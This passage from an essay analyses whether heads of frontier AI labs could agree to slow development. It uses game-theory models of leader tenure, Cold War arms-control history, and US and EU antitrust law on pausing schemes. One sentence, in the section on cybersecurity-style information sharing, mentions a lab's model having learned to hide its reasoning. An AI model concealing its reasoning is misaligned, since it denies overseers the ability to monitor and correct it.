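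Altman's return in 2023 fits the claim fairly well. He had no legal right to the job, and the people who got it back for him had money at stake, since OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind in August 2026 after delays to its models, although nobody has shown that the delays were the reason. By contrast, nobody could remove Zuckerberg when Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in 2025, and he responded by reorganising the people who built them.

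OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 fits this pattern less easily. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. It later said the pause had "a real competitive cost", in the essay summarised by Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Huamani and Chan reported that it also put off its stock-market listing while the safety work continued. Altman's lenders evidently tolerated some delay. He was still chief executive in December. OpenAI's valuation, $852 billion at the time of the May verdict, had reached $1.25 trillion by November, according to HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman* (2026).

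That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the pause was short and OpenAI stayed near the front. But it does suggest that the lenders' condition is closer to "don't fall behind" than to "never slow down". A lab that slows together with its rivals under a pacing agreement does not fall behind them, so the borrowed-power argument is much stronger against a lab that stops alone than against a joint slowdown.

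The co-founders' special voting share and the trust that picks most directors protect Amodei from outside shareholders, but not from the board itself. That protection would fade slowly. Even after the loss of most founders triggered its expiry, the share would last another 450 days, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies once favoured as a defence against takeovers.

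A company's success does not guarantee that its founder will stay in charge either. Jensen Huang had led Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, for 33 years when the company announced on 12 November 2026 that he had resigned with immediate effect. Four days earlier, its board had opened an independent investigation after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026) notes that neither the announcement nor the regulatory filing gave a reason. Nvidia is not a frontier lab, and the investigation may have had nothing to do with his decision, but the company's market position was a poor guide to how long he would stay.

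### Years in office

| Leader | Post | Period | Years in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikita Khrushchev | Soviet party leader | September 1953 to October 1964 | 11.1 |
| John F. Kennedy | US president | January 1961 to November 1963 | 2.8 |
| Leonid Brezhnev | Soviet party leader | October 1964 to November 1982 | 18.1 |
| Richard Nixon | US president | January 1969 to August 1974 | 5.6 |
| Ronald Reagan | US president | January 1981 to January 1989 | 8.0 |
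| Yuri Andropov | Soviet party leader | November 1982 to February 1984 | 1.2 |
| Konstantin Chernenko | Soviet party leader | February 1984 to March 1985 | 1.1 |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | Soviet party leader | March 1985 to August 1991 | 6.5 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | Since 2004 | Nearly 23 |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Google; also Alphabet since 2019 | Since 2015 | 11 at Google, 7 at Alphabet |
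| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Since 2019, with a break of a few days in 2023 | Over 7 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Since 2021 | Over 5 |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI, now SpaceXAI | Since 2023 | Over 3 |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Head of Google DeepMind | Since August 2026 | 0.3 |

The lab chiefs are still serving, so their figures, which run to December 2026, understate their eventual tenures. For a personal relationship, though, the overlap between two leaders matters more than either one's total. Kennedy and Khrushchev overlapped for 2.8 years, Nixon and Brezhnev for 5.6, and Reagan and Gorbachev for 3.9. Altman and Amodei have both run rival companies since 2021, longer than any of those pairs overlapped except Nixon and Brezhnev.

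Reagan's experience shows how turnover can delay a negotiation. Three of the four Soviet leaders he faced died in office within 28 months, and he met none of those three as president. His first summit with a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, took place in Geneva in November 1985, almost five years into his presidency. Gorbachev stayed in office, and just over two years after that meeting the two men signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. Gorbachev's willingness to make concessions had much to do with that, and Chernenko might not have signed any treaty even if he had been healthy enough to serve ten years.

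### The value of the next round

The earlier formula for repeated games can include tenure. The payoffs (T > R > P > S) and the threat to stop cooperating for good stay the same. Let d be the weight a chief gives the next round relative to this one, and p the chance that both chiefs are still in post when it comes.

A chief who keeps the deal gets R in every round, worth R / (1 − dp) altogether. If he cheats, he gets T once and P afterwards, worth T + dpP / (1 − dp). Keeping the deal is at least as good when

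d × p ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Rounds under a successor drop out of the comparison if successors start afresh, because the chief's cheating would not affect them.

For illustration, if T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. Suppose also that each chief has an 85 per cent chance of keeping the job for another year, which implies an average stay of between six and seven years. If their departures are independent, the chance that both stay for the year is 0.85², or about 0.72.

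If the labs can respond to each other every quarter, p is the fourth root of that figure, about 0.92, and a chief will keep the deal if d is at least 0.54. If they can respond only every five years, p is about 0.20, and even a perfectly patient chief will cheat.

The interval here is the time it takes to detect cheating and respond, regardless of the agreement's length. SALT I's Interim Agreement had a five-year term, but satellites could reveal a new missile silo long before the silo was finished. An evaluator who reported monthly from inside each lab would shorten the interval further, making short tenures less of a problem.

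The formula still assumes that the contest lasts as long as the chiefs do. Many people in the labs think it might not, because one company could gain a lead that the others cannot close, or governments could take the decisions away from the companies. If q is the chance that the contest is still open at the next round, the condition becomes d × p × q ≥ 0.5. With a 30 per cent chance each year that the contest ends, independent of who stays in post, the figures are as follows.

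| Time between moves | Both chiefs still in post (p) | And the contest still open (p × q) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1 year | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 2 years | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 5 years | 0.20 | 0.03 |

At quarterly intervals there is still room to cooperate. At yearly intervals there is almost none, since d would have to be about 0.99.

A contest that may end soon also undermines cooperation in a second way, because the lab that cheats just before the end might win everything. Suppose T rises to 15 for a single quarter while the other payoffs stay the same. The threshold for that quarter is (15 − 3) / (15 − 1), or about 0.86, which is higher than the 0.84 in the table. Two chiefs who had cooperated for years could stop at that point, even though neither had changed in character.

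American presidents had the related problem of a known last day in office. If both players know which round is the last, each gains by cheating in it. Since both will cheat then anyway, the threat of retaliation can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Lab chiefs have no term limits, but they have private guesses about when the contest will end, and a chief who became sure of the date would reason the same way.

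The Cold War test ban held after both its principals had gone, although this model, taken literally, implies that it should have been in trouble. The Soviet and American governments expected to deal with each other for decades, whoever led them, and each could punish the other country for cheating. Companies can also sustain agreements this way if they expect to last. A leader's tenure matters most when the other side trusts or threatens that leader personally.

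### Punishing leaders and testing newcomers

McGillivray and Smith model such personal threats in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000). In their model, a country that has been cheated refuses to cooperate only while the leader responsible stays in office. His citizens can restore cooperation by replacing him. If replacing him is easy enough, they will do it, and a leader who values his job will foresee this and keep the agreement. They say the theory also applies to firms.

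The effect can be large. Write V for what a leader gains from each round in office. The weight he must give to the next round falls from (T − R) / (T − P) to

(T − R) / (T − R + V).

With McGillivray and Smith's figures, T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and V = 10, the threshold falls from one-half to one-eleventh. Citizens will remove a cheat as long as they lose no more by doing so than (R − P) × d / (1 − d), the value to them of the future cooperation they would regain. Both leaders have to be removable, because if either is secure, the ordinary threshold applies to both.

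This complicates the case for founder control. A chief executive whom nobody can dismiss will probably still be in charge next year, which raises p, but he also has less to fear from cheating. If Zuckerberg broke an agreement with OpenAI, Meta's other shareholders could not replace him to mend relations. Anthropic's board could replace Amodei. OpenAI's board can formally dismiss Altman, but when it did so in 2023, most employees threatened to quit and he was back within days. The best counterpart for a rival would be someone who can be dismissed only for breaking his word.

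None of the three removals described above was of that kind. Nixon resigned over Watergate, Altman's board said he had not been consistently candid with it, and Khrushchev's colleagues were tired of his erratic rule, although they also held the Cuban crisis against him. McGillivray and Smith answer that a threat strong enough to work will seldom have to be carried out, but they concede that this makes their prediction hard to test directly.

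A greater difficulty for AI companies is that shareholders might not want to remove a leader who cheats. The model allows for citizens who benefit from cheating, since they still gain by dismissing the leader afterwards and resuming cooperation. But if a lab has won the contest by cheating, there is no cooperation to resume, and its shareholders would be more likely to reward its chief than dismiss him. Cheating may also be hard to establish. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* extends the argument to a game in which leaders choose how far to cooperate and observe each other imperfectly. Compliance with a pacing agreement would be at least as hard to observe, and a chief might lose his job because of a rumour.

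Replacing a leader is also risky because the other side doesn't know what the new one will put up with. Wolford (2007), in *The Turnover Trap*, models crises in which a state's successive leaders differ in resolve and only the leader himself knows his own. A new leader has reason to look tougher than he is, because a reputation for weakness would hurt him in every later dispute. His rivals, in turn, have reason to test him. Binghamton University's *Turnover test* (2026) explains that this is a trap because both sides do things that make a fight more likely, even though both would rather avoid one.

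Kennedy's first months fit the pattern. He had been president for less than five months when Khrushchev pressed him over Berlin at Vienna, and he responded that summer by asking Congress for more troops and money. Gorbachev's first months don't fit, because within five months of taking office he had stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same.

In *Same as the Old Boss?*, Wu, Licht and Wolford found a pattern in such differences across disputes between rival states from 1918 to 2007. Escalation was more likely under new democratic leaders who came from a different party than their predecessors, and under new autocrats with close ties to the previous regime. This risk fell as the two sides learned about each other, which is perhaps the clearest evidence here that familiarity helps even between enemies.

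Google DeepMind is the only American frontier lab with a new head. Kavukcuoglu was promoted from within a secure organisation, and within four months he was telling reporters that staying at the frontier came before everything else. Wolford's theory predicts such talk from a new leader, but almost any head of an AI lab would say the same, so a rival can infer little from it until they have dealt with him for a while.

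Turnover can also encourage patience. The political scientist Robert Schub, whose research PRI (2021) describes, argues that a state facing a hostile leader may hold back if it expects a more peaceful successor soon. He found that when a rival spent heavily on its military, frequent changes in its leadership made the other state less likely to choose war. A lab chief could likewise put up with a reckless competitor for a year in the hope of a more careful successor, but not if he thought the contest would be over by then.

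## What does the law forbid lab chiefs to agree, and what could it enforce?

Two lab chiefs who expect to stay in office and want to slow down together still have to ask their lawyers what they may say to each other. Cold War leaders did not have this problem. From February 1969 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, held private talks with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and each man reported to his own leader. In May 1971 these talks revived SALT with a compromise under which the two governments would negotiate limits on missile defences and offensive missiles together. The official American delegation resented learning of the deal only shortly before Nixon announced it, but Kissinger had broken no law. The 1961 statute under which the SALT agreements went to Congress restricted the obligations a president could take on, but not what he could discuss.

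If the heads of two AI companies opened a similar channel and used it to agree how fast each would build, they might be committing a crime. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The weapons Nixon and Brezhnev were limiting had no paying customers, but AI labs sell subscriptions, and a customer can argue that a slower lab sells a worse product.

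### How a conversation becomes evidence

In February 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, spoke by phone with Howard Putnam, the president of Braniff. Their airlines dominated Dallas–Fort Worth airport and were losing money competing with each other there. Crandall told Putnam, "Raise your goddamn fares twenty percent. I'll raise mine the next morning." Putnam replied that they couldn't talk about pricing, and Crandall said they could talk about anything they wanted. Braniff kept its fares where they were, and Putnam gave the Justice Department a tape of the call.

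Braniff had refused, so there was no agreement and section 1 did not apply. The government instead sued American and Crandall under section 2, for attempted monopolisation. A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 1984. The court held that the offer itself could be an illegal attempt, since the two airlines together would have had monopoly power. American and Crandall settled the following year.

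A lab chief who privately proposes a slowdown to a rival gives that rival evidence that could be used in an antitrust case. Dobrynin could have embarrassed Kissinger by leaking what he said, but he could not have had him sued. When the State Department and the Russian foreign ministry published both men's records of their talks in 2007, the readers were mostly historians. Under the Justice Department's leniency policy, the first company to report a cartel and cooperate can escape prosecution while the others face it. A secret pact between labs would therefore give each chief a reason to report the other that has nothing to do with AI.

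The maximum criminal penalties are $100 million for a company, and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual, though a court can set a higher fine based on the gain or loss. In practice, prosecutors reserve criminal charges for plain cartels, such as secret price-fixing, so a chief who openly announced a safety agreement would be more likely to face civil suits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) says these could come from the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general or private parties. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their loss. If a pact made a subscription worth $1 a month less to 50 million people for six months, the loss would be $300 million and the damages $900 million.

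Talking in public carries some risk too. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, and asked to represent other subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it. According to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they trace the alleged coordination back to the July staff statement. They don't object to a company choosing on its own to slow down, but they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in the words of the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

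The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required such plaintiffs to allege facts that point to a real agreement, since companies can behave alike without one. Praising a rival's essay is much weaker than promising to do what it recommends, and Amodei had asked for government help because he thought some coordination would be legally difficult. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the case was still pending in November, when the judge refused on procedural grounds to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants. Even a weak suit gives a lab chief's lawyers a reason to keep him quiet the next time a rival makes an offer.

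### Would a safety motive help?

American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal per se, so a court condemns them without hearing any justification. A pacing agreement could look like a restriction of output, because the labs would be promising to develop and release less than they otherwise would.

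The choice between the two tests would probably decide the case. Holland & Knight, a law firm that analysed Amodei's proposal, thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court has classed as a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to suppress competition. The firm suggests that labs would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own development timetable. That is sensible legal advice, but a lab that follows it gets no assurance that its rivals are slowing down.

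Courts sometimes make exceptions to the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply it to an agreement among colleges limiting televised football, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some restraints. The colleges still lost under the rule of reason. A lab could try a similar argument, but it would have to explain why frontier AI cannot exist without an agreement to build it slowly, even though several labs are already building it without one.

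The rule of reason might not help much either, because it weighs effects on competition, and safety may not count as such an effect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not argue otherwise in court.

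If labs told a judge that competition makes AI dangerous, they would be making the engineers' argument with higher stakes, so the precedent fits uncomfortably well. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some room to distinguish the two cases. The engineers' clients were at least parties to the contracts, whereas an AI catastrophe would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing from the labs. A judge might also be more forgiving of a pause triggered by an independent test. But a company's general counsel has to decide whether to risk years in court on these distinctions.

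### Four ways to pause

The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it and the other developers stop working on similar models. They resume once they have investigated the problem and reached agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, and the ratings of legal risk below follow Felstead's analysis.

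| Version | What the labs do | Who enforces it | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself whether to pause | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | All sign a contract to pause if any lab's model fails | The labs, through contractual penalties | High, with a real chance of per se treatment |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs with the same auditor and pauses when told to | The auditor | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
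| Required pausing | Each obeys a law that orders the pause | A regulator | None for obeying the law |

Anthropic's six-week delay in November and OpenAI's break in training in September were voluntary pauses that did not depend on a promise from anyone else. A lab runs into more legal difficulty when it makes its restraint conditional on what its rivals do. Anthropic's research institute wrote in 2026 that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so. This is probably harmless as a statement of policy, but if a rival answered "we accept", the exchange would begin to resemble a contract.

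OpenAI's charter has had a similar clause for years. It promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead points out that a company can stop competing on its own but needs a rival's consent to assist it. The clause could therefore become an agreement to restrict output once OpenAI used it.

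Alaga and Schuett preferred the mutual auditor to a direct agreement. They thought that separate contracts with a third party would probably avoid the antitrust problem, though they stressed that they were not antitrust experts. The law is less favorable than they hoped, because courts have found a single conspiracy where competitors each made a separate deal with the same intermediary, knowing that the others were doing so. Apple lost a case of this kind in 2015 over the contracts it had signed with five book publishers. A court would have more sympathy for an auditor with objective tests and no product to sell than for Apple, but a failed test at one lab would still stop work at another.

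To make a pause dependable, labs need to notify each other, verify that work has stopped and punish anyone who cheats, but each of these arrangements is proof of an agreement and so makes the pause easy to prosecute. Without them, the chiefs have little except each other's word. Antitrust law therefore pushes them towards deals in which personal relationships would matter most, while making it risky to have the conversations that build those relationships.

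A lab that kept to an illegal agreement while its rival cheated also could not sue to enforce it, because American judges will not order a company to restrain trade unlawfully. Even a lawful contract might not prevent cheating. Alaga and Schuett note that a court might only order the cheating developer to pay damages, which a developer close to a very profitable model might treat as a business expense.

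### The lawful routes and their limits

Much cooperation between labs is probably lawful already. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results, and labs share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Felstead expects that most joint testing and incident reporting would survive the rule of reason. Lab chiefs who want to know each other better can therefore do so by discussing evaluations and security, as long as they don't discuss release dates.

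Under the Justice Department's business review procedure, companies can ask in advance whether it would sue over a plan. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it does, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention and does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Labs may also have feared the third reply, which would make the plan public without protecting it from a lawsuit.

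The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research stronger protection. It guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages instead of treble damages. Labs could probably use the act to design safety tests together, but it probably does not cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of products and most agreements that restrict a member's other research. Felstead proposes that Congress add a narrow exception for pauses that are time-limited, open to review and tied to a specific safety trigger.

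Officials most often cite cybersecurity as the precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a statement that companies could properly share technical information about cyber threats, and the following year Congress exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models and helping to address them. A lab benefits from knowing that a competitor's model has learned to hide its reasoning, just as it benefits from knowing about a new virus. But neither the 2014 statement nor, on its face, the draft exemption would let two lab chiefs agree to train models more slowly.

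The president could sponsor an agreement himself. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows him to consult industry about voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defence, and gives companies that join an approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Of the existing routes, this comes closest to covering a real pacing agreement, but the president would have to want one and be willing to argue that slowing AI contributes to national defence.

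Lab chiefs can already discuss pace fairly safely in one case, when they are lobbying for a law together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Altman, Amodei and Musk could therefore meet to negotiate the text of a bill that would slow all of them down, provided they really were lobbying and did not start observing the terms among themselves. Such a meeting would look a lot like a summit, but Congress would have to enact whatever they agreed.

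### The exemption dispute of 2026

Amodei's September essay said the government could mediate discussions between labs or at least permit them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". This is less than the essay's critics sometimes suggest he asked for. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman as saying he saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

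Current and former antitrust officials were unimpressed by the idea of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", and according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted that companies asking for both were sincere. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Joe Biden, said there was no AI exemption from existing laws and that those laws could already deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought current law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, agreed that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. A law-firm article on Mondaq collects these remarks, which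 show unusually close agreement between appointees of two hostile administrations.

Practising lawyers who work on these problems for labs are more worried, though to different degrees. Holland & Knight sees significant risk in any coordinated pacing. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks that existing routes leave labs more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver implies.

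Much of the disagreement comes from using "safety cooperation" for two different activities. Kanter, who says it is legal, means sharing information about threats and fixing vulnerabilities, and Felstead would mostly agree with him. Felstead calls it risky because he means agreeing to pause, which Kanter would probably agree looks like a cartel. The remaining dispute is whether the law should forbid a pause that might prevent a catastrophe. Officials who think each company can make its own products safe see no reason to permit one. Anyone who accepts Amodei's claim that no lab can realistically slow down by itself has to look for a lawful way for several labs to slow down together.

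Outside specialists mostly sided with the officials on the exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts whether coordinated slowing needs special protection. Most opposed a statutory exemption but would have welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that if regulators started to weigh gains in safety against lost competition, other industries would soon claim social benefits of their own. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

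The two agencies have been slow to issue guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into replacing them, and several respondents asked for protection for safety work. In September Woodward said the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI. The Chamber's experts were still asking for it on 17 November, which suggests that the agencies had issued none by then. The old guidelines would have been little help with a pause anyway. They presumed that a research venture was lawful if at least three comparable independent efforts remained outside it, and a pacing agreement that left out three frontier labs would have little value.

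An American waiver would not exempt these companies from competition law in Europe, where they all sell their products. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. Alaga and Schuett warn that even talking about plans to pause could infringe it, and EU judges have held that a single meeting can establish collusion. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

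European law provides a general defence. An agreement is lawful if it improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it. Labs could argue that safer models are technical progress and that achieving them requires a joint pause. But if all the leading labs joined, it would be hard to show that the pause did not eliminate competition. Companies also generally have to assess their own agreements and find out later whether the Commission agrees.

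### An authority above the labs

The superpowers could make any agreement they liked, but nobody could enforce it for them. The ABM Treaty provided for a joint commission where each side could raise complaints in private, but the commission had no power to rule on them. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The United States could protest, build something in response or leave the treaty, but it had no court that could order the Soviet Union to demolish the radar.

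An American law limiting the pace of AI would bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI whether or not their leaders had agreed to it or got along. It would also remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal requirement is not conspiring with anyone.

The effect on trust follows from the game described earlier, with the same payoffs: R if both labs slow, P if both race, T for racing alone and S for slowing alone. Suppose a regulator catches a lab that races illegally with probability c and imposes a penalty worth F. Slowing is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

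c × F > T − R and c × F > P − S.

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the expected penalty must exceed 2. If the regulator catches half of all violations, F must exceed 4. A chief facing such a penalty can be wrong about his rival's character and still make the right decision, as long as he judges the regulator accurately.

No American law yet limits how fast a lab may develop AI. In *United States*, Tam describes federal policy as largely voluntary and notes that bipartisan bills in Congress to require audits and create ways to suspend dangerous systems have not become law. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The maximum fine under California's act is $1 million per violation, which is negligible for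 a company worth over a trillion dollars, so a law limiting pace would need a stronger sanction, such as the power to keep a model out of use.

In his November essay, Amodei offered five principles for such a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government would learn what each lab was doing through the first three and use that knowledge to hold the labs back through the last two. This resembles an arms treaty with inspections, except that a government replaces the other party. Amodei still rejects an outright halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. An American statute also could not stop a lab in China from training a model there.

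Private groups are seeking similar results in court. In November four nonprofit organisations, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a California state court. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health in breach of the state's unfair competition law, and want the court to bar them from developing or deploying new models. An order that broad seems unlikely. But four of these companies have now been sued twice within two months, first for allegedly agreeing to slow down and then for continuing to build, and only a government can be asked to settle both complaints.

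The US government may not want to enforce a pause. Trump responded to the September proposals by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and Alaga and Schuett foresaw that regulators under political pressure might decline to enforce a pausing law even if one existed. A lab chief who relies on the law is therefore trusting the next few administrations to enforce it, though he and his rivals can share that trust without ever having spoken to each other.

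The more common objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Ferguson's remark about moats is a version of this. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, grants that many people at the labs sincerely hold their views on safety. But he argues in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that they also have a commercial motive, because cheaper models that anyone can download are catching up with theirs. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that the gap had narrowed to just over four months. With a gap that small, a rule that slowed everyone by two or three months would matter a great deal, though less than one that downloadable models could not satisfy.

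Some of Amodei's principles are more open to this charge than others. An audit or a team of embedded evaluators costs roughly the same at a small company as at a large one, so those requirements would burden newcomers most unless the law exempted them. A waiting period before a model may help to build its successor would most slow the leading labs, including Anthropic. If Congress passed the audits but dropped the speed limits, Ferguson would have a strong case. The labs would gain protection from new competitors, and their chiefs would still have to trust each other about the pace of development.

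## How many leaders have to agree?

Until Congress passes the kind of law Amodei wants, a pacing agreement needs the consent of every lab that could undermine it, and each lab's leader has to judge all the others. The number of relationships among n leaders is n(n−1)/2, so going from five leaders to ten raises the number from 10 to 45.

Suppose any two leaders have a 0.8 chance of believing each other's promises, independently of every other pair. Five leaders form ten pairs, and the chance that all ten believe each other is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A deal may not need all ten. If the leaders form a chain in which each has to trust only his neighbours, only four pairs matter, and the chance rises to 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If any set of trusting pairs that connects all five leaders is enough, the chance is 99 per cent.

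| Leaders | Pairs | Chance that every pair works | Chance that working pairs connect everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 3 | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 10 | 11% | 99% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.004% | Over 99.9% |

More parties therefore make a deal harder to reach if everyone has to trust everyone else directly, but they can make it easier if go-betweens can pass on assurances. Two hostile leaders can still reach a deal this way. At Camp David in 1978, Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt argued so badly in their first meetings that Jimmy Carter kept them apart for most of the next ten days and carried drafts between them, and they still signed. Unlike Carter, a lab chief who mediated between two others would be competing with both.

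Independence is probably a poor assumption. Suppose instead that trust fails only when a particular chief is unreliable, and that two reliable chiefs always get along. For each pair to keep its 0.8 chance of trust, each chief must be reliable with probability √0.8, or about 0.89. The chance that all five are reliable is then about 57 per cent, much higher than the 11 per cent under independence. But go-betweens don't help in this case, because nobody can vouch for a chief who won't keep his word.

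### Catching and punishing a cheat

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group do little for a shared goal partly because nobody notices who has stopped contributing. In a small group, the others notice the loss and can respond. Olson treated companies in a market as a special case, because firms that hold back output to raise prices need almost everyone to join. A single firm outside the agreement can expand and take most of the gain. AI labs that agreed to slow down would have the same problem with a lab that kept going.

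Kenneth Oye (1985) applied similar reasoning to states in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*. With more players, each has more to learn about the others' interests, and it is more likely that one of them is too impatient to cooperate or cannot tell cheating from compliance. Punishment is also harder. Two states can answer a violation in kind, but when one of many cheats, the others must either let it go unpunished or retaliate in a way that may also hurt those who complied.

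If Meta secretly sped up, for example, OpenAI could speed up in response, but that would also threaten Anthropic and Google, which had kept their word. A better punishment would hurt only Meta. Its competitors could perhaps persuade suppliers not to sell it chips, but organising such a boycott would risk another antitrust suit.

Adding leaders also worsens the problems of tenure and rumours described earlier. With the same odds, the chance that everyone is still in post a year later falls from 72 per cent with two chiefs to 44 per cent with five. Suppose also that an innocent lab has a 5 per cent chance each quarter of looking guilty. A chief with four rivals then has a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a quarter, nearly four times the chance with one rival.

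### What the superpowers could settle alone

Cold War arms control involved many more governments than the summits did. Britain helped negotiate the 1963 test ban, and more than a hundred governments had signed it by the time it took effect. France and China refused to sign. Kennedy had asked Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop China from getting the bomb, but Khrushchev was not interested. China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964. France went on testing above ground until 1974, and China until 1980.

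The superpowers kept to the ban anyway. French and Chinese tests spread fallout, but neither country came close to matching the American or Soviet arsenal, so the superpowers could tolerate the holdouts.

The United States and the Soviet Union had less freedom with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because it required other countries to give something up. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva. Other members held out for further commitments, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Earlier, the Soviet Union had refused to accept a treaty while the United States was planning a shared NATO nuclear force that might give West Germany a role. The treaty took effect in 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other countries had ratified it. France and China did not join until 1992.

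Allies affected even the bilateral agreements. During SALT I the Soviets wanted to count British and French missile submarines, and the Americans refused. In 1987 the Soviets objected to 72 West German missiles that carried American-controlled warheads. Chancellor Helmut Kohl, who was not a party to the talks, resolved the dispute that August by promising to dismantle the missiles if the superpowers reached a deal. Five West European countries that hosted American missiles also had to admit Soviet inspectors.

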